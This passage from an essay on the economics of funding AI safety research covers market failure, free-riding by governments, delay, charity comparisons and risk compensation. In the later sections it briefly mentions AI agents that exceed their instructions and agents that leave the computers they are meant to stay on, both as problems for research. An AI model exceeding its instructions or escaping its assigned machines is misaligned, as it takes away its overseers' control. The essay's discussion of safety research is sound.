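Companies have good reasons to pay for some safety research. Customers want systems that follow instructions, and companies don't want their products to break into other people's computers. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, while society's losses have no such limit. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything costs shareholders $10 billion, not counting the risk to their own lives. By the usual valuation of lives, a 1 per cent chance of extinction costs Americans $34 trillion.

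Competition makes this worse. In Gilson's article, Jones describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that slows down does not stop the others, and each can tell itself that it ought to stay in the race because it is safer than its rivals. Jones suggests taxing the advanced chips that AI runs on to fund safety research.

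Lashkari thinks economists still have to show that AI companies' own decisions are inefficient and specify which costs fall on others. That is reasonable, and the answer probably depends on the type of research. Fire insurers tested wiring for fire risk but neglected shocks. Similarly, AI companies will probably fund work that makes their systems reliable, but they have much less reason to study how to support the people those systems replace, or to publish safety techniques that competitors could use for free.

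Governments are also tempted to let others pay. Chevalier found that hardly any country apart from the United States and the members of the European Space Agency spends meaningful sums on asteroid defence, though all countries benefit from it. She expects some countries to rely on others' alignment research too. This is unfair to those who pay, but it doesn't make the research less useful, because a country that copies a safety technique for free still becomes safer.

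### Whether money buys results

Spending might also fail to produce useful research if too few people can do it or there is no promising line of work. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable.

Gans overstates the point, since researchers can now at least test remedies on AI agents that exceed their instructions. Some research is also worth funding even if it prevents nothing, because it shows how large the danger is, as the physicists' 1942 calculation did.

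Lashkari makes a related criticism of Jones's model, in which society decides once how much to spend and then waits. In reality, people learn about the danger as they develop and use AI. A funder can therefore pay for several small projects, see which ones reduce failures, and expand those. This favours a budget that starts well below $100 billion and can grow quickly. A drawback is that research on some of the most important problems may be slow to show results.

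### Other uses of the money

Even research that is worth its cost may be a poor choice if something else does more good. On the western rivers, a compulsory test that filled boilers with water under pressure probably saved more lives than the experiments did, and bans on white phosphorus ended phossy jaw in Finland and Denmark before French chemists had found their substitute. Campaigning for a good law can be cheap, but legislators have to know what to require, and nobody yet has a test for AI that is as dependable as the boiler test.

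Delay is another option. If AI would add 1 per cent, or about $300 billion, to American GDP in a given year, putting it off for a year would cost that much. The delay would be worthwhile if it removed slightly less than one hundredth of a 1 per cent risk. Delay is harder to justify if AI would save lives. Jones's slides summarise an earlier paper in which fairly cautious people would accept a risk of no more than 2 per cent that AI kills everyone in return for economic growth of 10 per cent a year. If AI also halved the death rate by curing diseases, they would accept a risk of about 25 per cent.

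Safety research and delay are hard to separate in practice. Lashkari notes that most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast it develops. For example, if a company has to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, the research needed for the proof delays the release. Chevalier warns that restrictions in one country might lead poorer countries, which have more to gain from rapid growth, to take greater risks themselves.

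Spending on safety research is harder to justify when it is compared with charity than under the American government's test. A reader commenting on Impatient_Longtermist's post points out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's calculation. At that price, $3.4 billion would save 680,000 people, if the charities could use so much money equally well. A 1 per cent risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths among the world's 8 billion people. To save as many lives as the charities, the same sum spent on safety research would have to eliminate about 1/120 of that risk, whereas 1/10,000 was enough to pass the government's test.

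Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones was addressing policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure and are responsible for their own citizens. That is a fair defence of Jones, but it will not satisfy a donor who can give to either cause. The donor's choice may depend on whether they count future generations, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing and malaria will not. A donor who counts them has a much stronger reason to fund research on extinction, but that reason is ethical and does not come from the record of past technologies.

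### When safety research adds to the danger

The most awkward objection is that safety research might make the world less safe by leading competing developers to release their systems sooner. Hatz's review includes a race model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues (2022) that has this result.

Suppose, for example, that a developer will release a system only if the chance of a disaster is below 5 per cent. Its current system has an 8 per cent chance, so it waits, and the public faces no risk from the system. Then researchers reduce the chance to 4 per cent. The developer releases the system, and the risk to the public rises from zero to 4 per cent. If the developer had been willing to release it at 8 per cent, the same research would have halved the public's risk.

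Whether safety research backfires depends on whether the danger it reduces had been holding people back. Mine owners used the safety lamp to open seams that had been too gassy to work. Peltzman expected drivers with seat belts to take more risks too, but he was mostly wrong. Few drivers had been going slowly only because their cars lacked belts.

For AI, both situations probably exist. Developers racing to release their systems whatever the risk will do less harm if the systems are safer. But a hospital or army that has refused to rely on AI because it makes mistakes may start relying on it once mistakes become rarer, and the remaining mistakes could then do more damage. That might still be worthwhile, as it was for those who needed the coal, but a funder should subtract the added risk from the benefit.

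Regulators could reduce this problem by lowering the legal limit on risk as systems improve, so that developers can't use up the whole gain in safety by releasing more dangerous ones. Funders can also favour work that does little to make a system ready for release, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or ways to detect that an agent has left the computers it is meant to stay on. Better detection may even slow deployment if it reveals failures the developer did not know about.
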